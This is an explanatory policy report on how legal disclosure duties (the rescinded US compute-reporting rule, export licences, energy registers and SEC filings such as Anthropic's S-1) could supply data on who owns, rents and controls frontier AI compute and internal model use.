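# Disclosure mandates as a source of data on who controls and deploys advanced AI

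## What needs to be known, and how to judge a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a regulator, a legislature, investors or the public. Investors can look up a listed company's debts because of one such duty, and patients can read about a medicine's side effects because of another. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build) the duties are recent and patchy. Most of what outsiders know comes from estimates, from the press and from whatever the companies choose to announce. A tracker, meaning someone who keeps a running dataset on who controls and deploys these systems, therefore has to work around four blind spots, areas with no systematic public data:

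- Frontier compute: who controls the largest clusters of AI chips?
- Internal use: what do unreleased models do inside the companies that built them?
- Government contracts: which agencies buy which AI systems, and on what terms?
- Classified programs: which AI systems do secret military and intelligence programs run?

Internal use matters even though the public never touches an unreleased model, because a company has its new model before its customers do and can use it for its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes such use as upstream of released products, since it affects which products appear later, and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, treats the lack of information about internal use as a governance problem in its own right. That gap has not closed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*,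 Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI research the leading developers have automated.

All four bear on how far AI could concentrate power. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people, and Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that AI workforces could remove that check, especially for whoever has the best models, which the public may never see. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), access to chips yields better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for the next chips. On the government side, Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. It is unclear how strong these forces are. Hadshar lists several that push the other way, such as lasting commercial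 competition, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because someone still has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. That seems right, so a tracker needs to cover contract terms and oversight as well as chip counts.

### Measuring computing power

Compute is the trade's word for computing power, and newcomers easily mix up its two measures. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, for instance a multiplication. Training, the process that builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, uses up some total number of FLOP. Hardware has a speed, in FLOP per second. The two relate as distance and speed do:

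total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds

The US state laws on frontier AI count a company as a frontier developer if it does a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, they finish a run of that size in just under twelve days. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and at 40 percent of the rated speed the run takes 29 days. With a tenth of the chips at that speed, it takes most of a year. Knowing that a company has passed 10^26 FLOP therefore tells us that it once did a run that large, but not how much hardware it has.

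For hardware, the nearest thing to a public register is the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. Measuring data centers by electrical power instead of computing capacity can change their ranking. In Epoch AI's ranking for the end of November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis led on both power (1,246 megawatts) and capacity (1.475 million H100-equivalents), but Amazon's New Carlisle site was second by power, while Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, was second by capacity.

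Inference is running a model after it has been trained. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes training as a large one-time effort and inference as a continuous demand that grows with every user. The same chips can often do either, so knowing how much computing capacity a company has does not show what it is used for. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a single inference total would not separate models answering customers from an unreleased model writing code for its own developer.

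A computing cluster is a set of AI chips with networking fast enough for them to work on one training run. A data center is not necessarily a cluster. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single data center, usually when they lie within about 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them. The difference can matter a good deal when estimating what a company can train. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to serve customers. A dataset that added up the chips at all of SpaceX's sites would have overstated the largest model the company could train in a single run.

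### Owning, leasing and controlling

Colossus 1 also shows why "whose chips are they?" has more than one answer. The owner holds legal title to the chips, while a tenant leases the right to use them for a time. Control, in the sense that matters for power, is the ability to decide what runs on the chips and to stop it. The owner and the tenant may each have part of that control.

The hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, own most of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. But by Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI was the largest user among the frontier developers at that date, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them rented. OpenAI would therefore be missing from a ranking of owners, as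 Oracle would be from a ranking of users.

Legal ownership itself can be unclear. An outside investor may own part of a data center through a joint venture, or a lender may hold the chips as collateral. Epoch AI says it assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures as a guide to a company's assets. No standard filing gives the numbers, so Epoch has to estimate them. For the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips, it starts from Nvidia's remark that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result against the buyers' capital spending.

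Leases raise a different question, which is how easily the tenant could lose the chips. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end on 90 days' notice, and added that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". The companies later amended the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that Anthropic's, from October, rules out notice before January 2027, while SpaceX's filings since June refer only to "a number of months". A tracker who wrote "Anthropic uses Colossus 1" in both June and October would have been right both times but missed the change in SpaceX's ability to take the site back.

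Some chips are harder to attribute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service and shares the revenue, but OpenAI has no operational control over those chips. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total by perhaps a quarter, on the tentative figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Inside a company such as Google, the chips and the AI laboratory share one parent, so an outsider has no lease to find. Epoch's 90 percent range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because nobody outside knows how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The range for OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, is 1.25 to 2.2 million, which is still wide, so even a useful voluntary figure leaves much to guesswork.

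A usable dataset needs columns for the owner, the user, and the terms on which the user could lose access. Epoch AI's data on individual sites already separate owner from user. The terms would have to come from contracts, mostly ones that someone has a duty to disclose.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

*International Transparency*, a chapter of Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's book *Full Disclosure*, finds that duties as different as accounting rules, disease surveillance and food labels share five elements: a policy purpose, named disclosers, a scope of information, a structure and vehicle for that information, and enforcement. For AI, it helps to divide these further and ask who must report, what triggers the duty, what they must report, to whom, how often, who may see the report, and what happens if it is false or late.

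Much goes wrong at the first two points, who must report and what triggers a report. A duty on model developers misses Oracle and CoreWeave, which own chips that developers rent, while a duty on chip owners alone misses most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The trigger might be the size of a training run, annual revenue, a product release, an accident or a calendar date. If it is release, a company that keeps a model to itself never has to report on it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also points out that if a law exempts "research" and regulates "deployment" without a clear line between them, a system in daily use inside the company can escape the duty.

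*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information that developers could report about internal use into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits of disclosing each against the risks. Some of this information suits a public document and some a private report.

That choice of recipient determines most of what a tracker can learn. A company that publishes gives everyone the information at once, and tends to write with competitors and journalists in mind. A company that files with a regulator can be franker, but outsiders learn nothing unless the regulator releases the filing or a total drawn from it. A duty to keep records and produce them on request is the weakest form for a tracker, because an official has to ask for the records and know enough to ask for the right ones.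 Inspectors can still use them later to check a company's filings. One law can combine several routes. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires public transparency reports, a summary of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to a state office every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and a yearly public report in which that office aggregates safety incidents.

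Fines alone can enforce a filing deadline, because the regulator can see that the date has passed, but they work against false filings only if someone can detect them.

### Six tests

Anyone tracking who controls and deploys advanced AI wants a time series, with the same quantity reported for the same companies at regular dates. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for measuring who has power over the direction of AI, depends on such series because the index is meant to be followed over time. Six tests show whether a disclosure duty can supply one.

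1. Coverage: does the duty reach everyone who matters for the question?
2. Content: do they report the quantity itself, or only talk about it?
3. Frequency: do reports arrive often enough to catch the change?
4. Comparability: do all reporters use the same units and definitions, year after year?
5. Access: who gets to see the filing, or at least a total drawn from it?
6. Verifiability: can anyone check it against independent evidence?

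Regulators elsewhere want much the same things. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, reported in 2025 that a lack of data made it hard to track banks' dependence on outside AI suppliers. It suggested monitoring that is representative, timely and, where possible, in line with common standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues for verifiability and treats laws like California's as a way to produce evidence, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it.

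Frequent disclosure matters more than it may seem, because an annual figure can be badly out of date before the next one arrives. According to Epoch, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it grows by about a third in a quarter and more than triples in a year.

Developers can all obey a disclosure duty without producing a consistent data series. Suppose a law requires three developers to report how much of their research AI systems now do. Each sends the regulator a confidential letter once a year, in its own words. In the first year, one developer gives the share of its code that AI wrote, another gives the number of AI agents at work, and the third writes that AI "substantially assists" its staff. In the second year, the first developer switches to the share of projects that AI led. The regulator now has six letters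 and almost no figures it can compare.

In the other version, the developers report two legally defined numbers on a quarterly form: the chip-hours they used for research, in H100-equivalents, and the part of those chip-hours that went to experiments an AI system designed and launched.

| Test | Annual confidential letter | Quarterly standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All three developers | All three developers |
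| Content | Whatever each developer chooses to describe | Two defined quantities |
| Frequency | Two reports each after two years | Eight reports each after two years |
| Comparability | Almost none, across companies or years | Same units and definitions throughout |
| Access | Regulator only | Regulator sees each form; the public sees a combined total |
| Verifiability | Little to check a phrase against | An inspector can compare the numbers with the cluster's job logs |

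The form does not guarantee accurate numbers. If no inspector checks the logs, the regulator may end up with a tidy series of wrong numbers, which could mislead more people than the letters would. A failure to publish or check filings is easier to repair than a failure to measure, because a regulator can release old filings later or send an inspector to check them while the logs survive. If the developers never measured the quantity, the early years of the series may be permanently lost.

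## Compute ownership: the rescinded US rules and the records that remain

From October 2023 to January 2025, US policy was that anyone with a very large AI cluster should report it to the federal government. If officials had carried out the policy, they would have had something close to a register of frontier compute, but no standing rule ever took effect. Anyone tracking compute ownership now has to piece it together from records kept for other reasons.

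### From executive order to proposed rule

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about AI models and computing hardware. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health) were to report their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. They were also to report who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster was to report its existence, location and computing power.

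An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it needs statutory authority to bind a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer industry for national defense. Presidents have mostly used the Act to make companies fill government orders first or to subsidise production, as both Trump and Biden did during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it also lets the president demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier orders had delegated those powers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs US export controls.

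BIS first used it on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September 2024, it proposed making this one-off survey an ongoing requirement in a Federal Register (2024) notice, with public comments due by 11 October. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and it has not issued one since.

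### What companies would have reported

Under the proposal, either of two activities would have made a company report:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

Planning to do either within six months also counted. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey. The order set a much lower threshold for these models, 10^23 operations.

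The reporting duty applied to "covered U.S. persons": US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. These organisations included universities and non-profits as well as companies. A foreign company with a cluster abroad did not have to report it, even if US companies had designed every chip in it.

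Reporting was to work in two stages. Each quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS to say which of the listed activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

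The list of topics for those questions is the weak point for anyone interested in ownership. BIS committed itself to asking about training activities, model weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The specific topics all concern models, and none covers where a cluster is, how fast it runs or who rents it, although the order had demanded location and computing power. BIS kept the right to ask about other things, so it might have asked about these, but the draft did not require it to. Read literally, the draft also required companies to report a cluster only if they were acquiring or developing one. A company that had finished building its cluster could argue that it was no longer doing either, and after seven quarterly emails it would stop reporting even though it still ran the cluster.

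BIS estimated the total burden on respondents at 5,000 hours a year and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about two working weeks for one person every quarter. The range of zero to 15 is surprisingly wide for an agency that had sent out a mandatory survey more than seven months earlier. The Federal Register notice cites Epoch AI, whose estimates outsiders also use, for its remark that the thresholds exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

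### Where the cluster threshold falls

How much hardware is 10^20 operations per second? An H100 has a rated speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is its "dense" speed, without sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and lets chipmakers advertise twice the figure. So:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

An H100 draws about 700 watts. A reasonable allowance is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster draws roughly 150 megawatts. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the cluster reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days, as calculated earlier.

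A cluster just large enough to report can therefore finish a training run just large enough to report in about a month. A company with half as many chips could do the same run in about two months, and would report the run but not the cluster.

All this assumes 16-bit numbers, which BIS never specified. Chips can also process numbers with more or fewer bits, and the number of bits is called the precision. Lower precision makes calculations less exact but faster, and on recent Nvidia chips each halving of the bits roughly doubles the rated speed. The next table shows how many H100s, or B200s from Nvidia's following generation, reach the threshold at each precision.

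| Precision | H100 chips at the threshold | B200 chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| 8-bit | 51,000 | 22,000 |
| 4-bit | No 4-bit mode | 11,000 |

A company's cluster of 60,000 H100s is rated at 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, so the company would have nothing to report. At 8 bits the same cluster is rated at 1.2 × 10^20, and the company would have to report every quarter. The draft's phrase "for AI training" doesn't settle which precision to use. Developers did most training at 16 bits when BIS wrote it, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits that same year. Two honest companies with identical clusters could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether to report, and a tracker would have mistaken their different readings of the rule for a difference in how much compute they owned.

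BIS already had a remedy in its chip export rules, which multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. A cluster threshold in those units would have covered the same machines whichever precision the owner chose. BIS did close a similar gap elsewhere in the draft by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which prevented companies from halving their totals by counting the pair as one.

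The networking condition also left owners a possible way to stay under the threshold. Machines in a cluster had to be "transitively connected", so if the first connects to the second and the second to the third, all three belong to the same cluster. An owner who put a slower link between two halves of a hall might have had two clusters, both under the threshold. The slower link would have made training across the halves harder, but this would have mattered little at a site that serves customers and rarely needs all its chips for one job.

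Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, has nearly fifteen times the computing capacity that would have triggered a report. BIS was supposed to update the thresholds as technology advanced, and it noted that this could keep the number of respondents down. But each increase would remove the smaller clusters from the data, so total compute might appear to fall even in a year of widespread construction. Anyone tracking compute over time would want BIS to publish, or at least keep, figures under both the old and new thresholds for a few quarters.

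### The case for the rule, and the objections

The rule's main benefit was early warning. Officials reading the April notifications would have known of every large training run and cluster that US companies planned before mid-October. Outside estimates can't match that for training runs, because satellite images can show a half-built data center but not a run that exists only in a company's schedule. Quarterly reports would also have kept up reasonably well with the industry's growth. BIS could in principle have checked what it received, because the Act allows inspection of books and premises.

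Critics had several objections, which differ a good deal in strength.

The most serious one concerns legal authority. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make sure that industry can supply the nation's defense, and using it to require safety test results for commercial chatbots is a stretch. BIS answered that military suppliers will need to build these models into their products, so the government must know who makes them and whether they are reliable and secure, and that it must also prepare for adversaries who use them. The Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of what the industrial base can do. That seems to make the cluster reports fairly safe from legal challenge, since counting large clusters is not so different from counting shipyards. The demand for red-team results seems more open to challenge, especially after June 2024, when the Supreme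 Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. No court ruled on the question, because the rule never took effect.

The complaint about burden is hard to take seriously. BIS estimated that reporting would take two weeks of one employee's time per quarter, which is very little for a company whose chips cost billions of dollars. The complaint would be stronger if the thresholds stayed fixed while hardware got cheaper, because universities and smaller firms would eventually cross them.

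Leaks are a better reason for worry, because BIS would have held the training plans of every leading US developer in one place, six months ahead of time, making it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it, but the same draft had companies send their notifications by email. Better security would help, and so would collecting less. An ownership register doesn't need the items a thief would most want, which are red-team results and descriptions of how companies protect their model weights.

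Others object that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and a model can also improve by computing for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to its training total. So a run below 10^26 operations may produce a more dangerous model than an older run above it. This objection to the model threshold is right and getting stronger, but it doesn't apply to the cluster threshold if the aim is to learn who controls computing power, because compute is then what the rule is meant to measure.

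The Act keeps such filings confidential, so the public would have seen none of them. For a tracker outside government, this is the largest shortcoming, though critics in industry had no reason to raise it.

### The power to ask again

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect this information but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS still runs industry surveys. On 16 November 2026, according to a Newsroom America listing, BIS and the Department of War jointly announced that they will survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. While the Act remains in force, BIS could survey cluster owners similarly without waiting for Congress, and could ask about location, capacity and tenants, which the 2024 draft left out.

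However, the power expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, as does most of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that are exempt from expiry, and the information power is not one of them. The Senate's version of a stopgap funding law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that defense production was among the programs it extended. Congress could extend the date again in another stopgap or in a larger year-end package. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the authority lapse in October and November 2025.

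The DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000. Neither fine would be large enough to deter the owner of a threshold cluster from refusing, so a survey would depend mainly on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

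### Which records show owners, and which show tenants

There is no compute register, so the other sources are records about exports, cloud customers and electricity, and outside estimates. The table includes some sources that lawmakers have only proposed and one that the government has withdrawn.

| Record | Shows the owner? | Shows the tenant? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Foreign buyers, sometimes through a middleman | Rarely | US officials, unless someone releases the records |
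| Reports under the AI Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | Yes, for large foreign sites | Unclear | US officials |
| Cloud customer identification (proposed) | Only the cloud provider | Foreign customers only | The provider, and US officials in some cases |
| EU data-center energy register | Yes, and the operator | No | Officials; the public gets totals |
| US Energy Information Administration surveys | No | No | The public gets totals |
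| Pending US data-center disclosure bill | The operator at most | No | Depends on the final text |
| Epoch AI's site estimates | Often | Often | Everyone |

#### Export licences

To get a licence to export restricted chips, a company must tell the Commerce Department what it is selling, how many, and to whom. Licence files are therefore among the few official documents that link a named company to a number of AI chips. Commerce keeps the files confidential, and the public first learned how much they contain in November 2026, when Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released some. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba.

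None of those chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the center of the approvals, to China. Because a licence only permits a sale, a tracker who entered these figures as holdings would have credited Chinese companies with hundreds of thousands of chips that they did not have. Trackers therefore need separate columns for approved, shipped and installed chips. The buyer on the form also isn't always the eventual owner. The two dozen or so companies that Commerce approved for the H200 included firms that assemble servers, presumably for someone else.

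Licences contain even less information about tenants. Until recently, a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in an overseas data center, and the paperwork would show only the data center's owner. Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this. One week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies. Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. An ownership table would have correctly listed it as a Singaporean company with many chips, but would not have shown whether it was helping to provide chips to China.

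The larger gap in export licence records is that sales within the United States need no export licence, and most of the largest known clusters are there.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have revealed more about who owns compute abroad. It placed countries in three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost without limit, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Most countries fell in the middle tier and faced caps, which a data center provider could raise by meeting security standards and agreeing to stringent reporting. Companies from allied countries that built above the caps also had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

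To enforce that percentage, the government would have needed to know each company's total computing power and how much of it sat in each country. It would have acquired, almost as a by-product, a worldwide record of the largest owners, probably a better one than the 2024 cluster rule would have produced. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule that set the percentage, which BIS now called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

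Newer measures focus on where chips are located. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, and members of Congress want to attach language from several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the year-end defense bill. Location checks would help catch smugglers but would add little to a dataset on control, because an unknown tenant may still be using a chip that is where it should be.

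#### Cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. They would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2 of Biden's order had called for this reporting, but the customer checks go back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021 under emergency powers over foreign commerce. Rescinding Biden's order therefore did not remove the legal basis for the checks. The department has still not finalised them.

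This scheme comes closer than any other official one to naming tenants, but it would name only foreign ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, but they would not appear in the data because they are American companies. The scheme was limited to foreign tenants because its purpose was to stop foreign hackers and rivals from using American servers anonymously. Extending the checks to domestic customers above some very large amount of compute would be technically simple, since a provider that leases out 100,000 chips knows who pays for them. But it would need a different legal basis, because the emergency powers concern foreign threats.

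#### Electricity

Large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide from the power company, and governments already collect data on electricity use. The European Union's reporting rules go furthest. Adopted in 2024, they require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report once a year to a European database. A cluster at the old American threshold would be about 300 times that size, so the rules should cover nearly every relevant cluster in the EU except those at military sites, which are exempt. The reports list each data center's owner, operator, location, installed power and energy use, but not its tenants or number of chips. Officials keep the entries for individual sites confidential and publish only totals, so a tracker can learn how much electricity a country's data centers use but not who owns them.

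The US Energy Information Administration has long asked utilities how much electricity they sell to homes, businesses, factories and transport. Data centers are mostly counted as businesses, along with shops and offices, so the figures don't show their use separately. In early 2024 the agency began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, and the industry sued. Within weeks the agency gave up the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. A compulsory survey of AI data centers could face a similar challenge, because the plaintiffs attacked the hurried procedure and the burden, and did not have to show that the government had no right to ask. BIS, by contrast, had first put its 2024 rule out for public comment.

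Congress may require more disclosure. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act. The bill would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such bills respond to voters' anger about electricity prices and water. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. It is uncertain whether any of these bills will become law under a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Warner's bill would not reveal who uses a site's computers. Adding a line that asks for the names of the largest tenants would make it far more useful for tracking who controls computing power, though companies would surely resist.

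Even accurate electricity data can give poor estimates of computing power. At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier, the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2 would supply about 830,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for the site is higher, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A tracker who knew the site's exact power but assumed H100s would miss over 40 percent of its capacity. The error grows with each generation of hardware and is largest for the companies that matter most here, those with the newest equipment.

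#### Epoch AI's site estimates

Epoch AI cannot compel anyone to disclose information, so it gathers data on individual sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is particularly useful because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. The number and type of cooling units on the roof and around the building therefore give an idea of how much power the data center can use. Epoch then estimates the computing capacity from the power and the likely type of chip.

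Epoch's data reveal more about who owns compute than any official record the public can see. They cover sites on American soil, which export licences do not, and often name the user as well as the owner. They can also include sites still under construction. But if an owner is discreet enough, Epoch can miss a site without anyone breaking the law. Under the 2024 rule, the owner of a large cluster would have broken the law by not reporting it, although a filing could have been false or, because of the precision problem, impossible to compare with others. Images also can't show how an owner divides a building among several customers. For that, Epoch depends on what the companies choose to say, or on the leases and compute contracts that some of them have to describe to investors.

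## Securities filings: investment, compute and market power

Companies must by law describe those leases and contracts to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires any company that sells shares to the public to publish what it owns, what it owes and what could go wrong, so that buyers can judge what the shares are worth. The rules were not written with AI in mind, but compute is a frontier developer's largest expense, and a company can't easily leave that out of its accounts.

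### What companies file, and when

A company must file reports with the SEC once it offers shares to the public or lists them on a US exchange. A private company must also file once it has more than $10 million in assets and about 2,000 shareholders of record. Few AI companies reach the shareholder threshold, because shares that employees receive as pay mostly don't count, and a fund that pools money from hundreds of people usually counts as one shareholder. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 without having to publish any accounts.

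The main documents are:

- Form S-1, the registration statement for a first sale of shares, which contains the prospectus for investors and which the company amends until the sale;
- Form 10-K, the annual report, with audited accounts;
- Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, which is shorter and unaudited;
- Form 8-K, the current report, due within four business days of certain events, such as signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business;
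- exhibits, the contracts and other papers that companies attach to these forms.

All of these filings go onto EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. A company may first submit its S-1 confidentially while SEC staff review it. The company must publish the drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026, and for almost five months the public knew its contents only through leaks.

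An S-1 can run to hundreds of pages, most of them of no use to a tracker. These are the parts to read:

| Part of the filing | What it gives | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow statement | Capital spending: money paid for buildings and equipment | How much of it bought AI chips |
| Notes on leases and purchase commitments | Future payments, often by year | Number and type of chips |
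| Note on major customers | Share of revenue from each customer above 10% | The customer's name |
| Related-party transactions | Deals with directors, executives and holders of more than 5% of a voting class | Investors whose shares carry no votes |
| Table of principal shareholders | Who holds the votes | Influence through supply contracts or loans |
| Risk factors | Dependence on suppliers, and sometimes the state of the technology | Measured quantities |

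### Materiality and redaction

Companies must disclose many facts only if they are "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be likely to consider it important. This depends on the company's size, so the same contract can be material to the buyer but not to the seller.

The smaller party's filings are the best place to start looking for large compute deals. For example, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of $15.6 billion a year. That average is more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but less than 4 percent of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which passed $400 billion that year. Alphabet would not have to include Anthropic in its note on major customers until Anthropic paid it over $40 billion a year.

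Companies must file their major contracts as exhibits. These include contracts outside the ordinary course of business and ordinary ones on which the business substantially depends, which for an AI developer may well include its compute deals. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact terms in these exhibits without asking the SEC first, if the terms are immaterial and of a kind the company treats as confidential. They must mark the redactions, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. Redaction rarely hides a contract's existence, but it is more likely to hide the details that someone tracking compute would want most, such as the price per chip-hour, the number of chips and the delivery dates.

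### What Anthropic spends its compute on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the first public disclosure of a stand-alone American frontier developer's accounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites the filing's figures for the first half of 2026, including revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion received more press coverage but matters little here, because about $72 billion of it is an accounting charge. Investors hold notes convertible into Anthropic shares, and the charge reflects the rise in those shares' value.

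The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of the company's compute went to customers.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Filed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
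| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | Inferred |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Inferred |
| Share of compute that served customers | At most 44% | At most 27% | Inferred from filed figures |

The last dollar figure is what remains after subtraction:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

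That is 66 percent of the total; a year earlier it was just over half. The cost of revenue comes from the filing, but treating all of it as compute is an assumption. It may also include costs such as customer support, which is presumably why Tom's Hardware calls 27 percent a maximum. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the growing share for research was probably in part a choice.

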